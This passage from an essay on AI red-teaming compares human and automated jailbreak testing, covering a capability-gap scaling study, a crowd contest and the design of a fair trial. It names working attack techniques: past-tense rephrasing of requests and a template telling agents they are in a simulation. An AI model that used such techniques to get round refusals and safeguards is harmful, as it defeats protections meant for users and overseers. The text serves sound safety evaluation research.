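GPT-Red also had the advantage of being built from a newer model than its target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They used four published methods in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another and revises them after each response. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers were 22 open-weight models, which the researchers first trained out of their safety behaviour so that they wouldn't refuse. Each attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

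The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, then quickly once it was higher.

To describe this pattern, they converted scores and success rates to log-odds. If $A$ is the success rate, $c$ the attacker's test score and $d$ the target's, the fitted curve has the form

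$$\log\frac{A}{1-A}=a+b\left(\log\frac{c}{1-c}-\log\frac{d}{1-d}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the capability gap. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the target, partly because some developers put more work into safety training than others.

Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast how often human attackers will succeed, treating a human as a model with a fixed score of 89.8%. With invented constants of $a=0$ and $b=2$, a human attacker would succeed 83% of the time against a target that scores 80%, and 18% of the time against one that scores 95%. The exact rates depend on the constants, but for any positive $b$, people will succeed less often if models keep improving and people don't.

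This forecast is extrapolated from experiments in which models, not people, attacked other models, and a test score is a crude measure of skill at manipulation. In the study, scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and mathematics. A person's ability also isn't fixed, since people can work in groups, use software and copy attacks that have worked before. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people have come up with strategies, such as putting a request in the past tense, that automated methods don't arrive at naturally and that work on many models once found.

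Some targets don't follow the curve either. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their test scores, probably because their developer had trained them heavily for safety.

Dziemian and colleagues' contest offers a rough check with real people, since much the same crowd attacked all 13 models. They found a correlation of only −0.31 between a model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions and the share of attempts that succeeded against it, and this could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly equal scores of around 85%, but 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The company that trained a model seemed to matter more than the model's capability.

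This suggests that, so far, more capable models haven't reliably been harder for people to attack. It doesn't refute the forecast, because with 13 models the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.74 to 0.29, and prompt injection may behave differently from jailbreaks.

The capability gap is at least as much of a problem for automated testing. If a company keeps the same automated attacker for three years so that its results stay comparable, the success rate will probably fall as the company's models become more capable, and part of that fall will be because the attacker is out of date. The company can replace the attacker with a newer one, which it can't do with people. It can then keep its results comparable by running the new attacker on its old models too, as Google does.

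### A fair trial

A fair comparison would give human and automated testers the same goals, access, judge and budget. Each of the three comparisons above met some of these conditions, but none met all.

The organisers should first define success in writing and draw scenarios that neither side has seen. They should assign people to scenarios at random and ask for the same effort on each, as Nasr and colleagues wished they had. They also need many more scenarios. Suppose the two sides get different results on 30% of scenarios, and one side's true success rate is ten percentage points higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial needs about 230 scenarios, eight times as many as Nasr and colleagues had.

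Equal access means that human and automated testers have the same information and can take the same actions. If the program gets a description of the defence, or can read the target's private reasoning, the human testers should get the same. Both should attack the same version of the system, with the same filters. It is also worth including people who can use the automated attacker, because that is closer to how companies work. OpenAI, for example, combines manual, automated and mixed methods.

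A report of the trial has to describe the human testers in enough detail for others to repeat it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by type of participant (security experts, subject experts, paid crowdworkers or members of the public), number of participants, and whether they worked alone or in teams. A program that beats crowdworkers may still lose to experts, so a company can't use a result for "humans" in general to decide which testers it could replace.

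The judge should not know whether an attack came from a human or an automated tester. People also need to check the judge's errors separately for each group. Each successful attack should be rerun several times, since one success may have been luck.

Matching the cost is harder, because much of an automated attacker's cost comes before the test. Let $T$ be the cost of developing the attacker, $N$ the number of systems on which the company will use it, and $R$ the cost of running it on one system and grading the results. The cost per system is then

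$$C_A=\frac{T}{N}+R$$

Suppose $T$ is \$1 million and $R$ is \$5,000. Testing 50 systems then costs \$25,000 per system, which would buy 185 hours of human work at \$135 an hour for a tester's time and the associated grading. Testing only five systems costs \$205,000 per system, enough for about 1,500 hours. The same automated attacker could beat 185 hours of human work and lose to 1,500, so the report should state $N$, the number of systems tested. It should also show how many scenarios the human testers and the automated attacker had each broken at several levels of spending, because the humans might lead at \$5,000 and the automated attacker at \$50,000.

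The trial should compare groups that cost the same, and it can do this without a new experiment for every group size. If $n$ people try a scenario and $s$ of them succeed, the chance that a random group of $k$ includes at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if 2 of 10 people succeed, a random group of three has a 53% chance of including at least one of them. The same formula works for repeated runs of a program. The organisers could then compare three people with as many runs as the same money would buy, instead of comparing a whole crowd with one run.

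Success rates don't show which failures each side found, even when the comparison is perfectly matched. Suppose people break 60 of 100 scenarios and a program breaks 70. If the program broke all 60 that people broke, the human testers added nothing. If only 30 scenarios were broken by both, together they broke all 100, and testing with the program alone would have missed 30. A trial therefore has to report how many failures were found only by people, only by the program, and by both.

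Organisers must decide beforehand when two attacks count as the same failure. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, all based on the pretence that the agent was in a simulation. They worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Counting each attack as a separate discovery would reward copying, but treating them all as one would hide how much damage the template could do. Organisers could report both the number of scenarios broken and the number of distinct techniques.

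The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both sides missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose people find 40 weaknesses, the program finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The program has found half of the weaknesses that people found. If it also found about half of all the weaknesses, there are about 100 in total. Together they have found 70, so about 30 remain. This assumes that the program is no more likely to find a weakness that people found than one they missed. In practice, both sides will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

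Gray Swan's contest would suit such a trial because it already has scenarios, judges and participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds between early 2026 and August. The organisers could give an automated attacker a fixed budget, enter it in a future round on scenarios its developer hasn't seen, and publish its results alongside the human contestants'.
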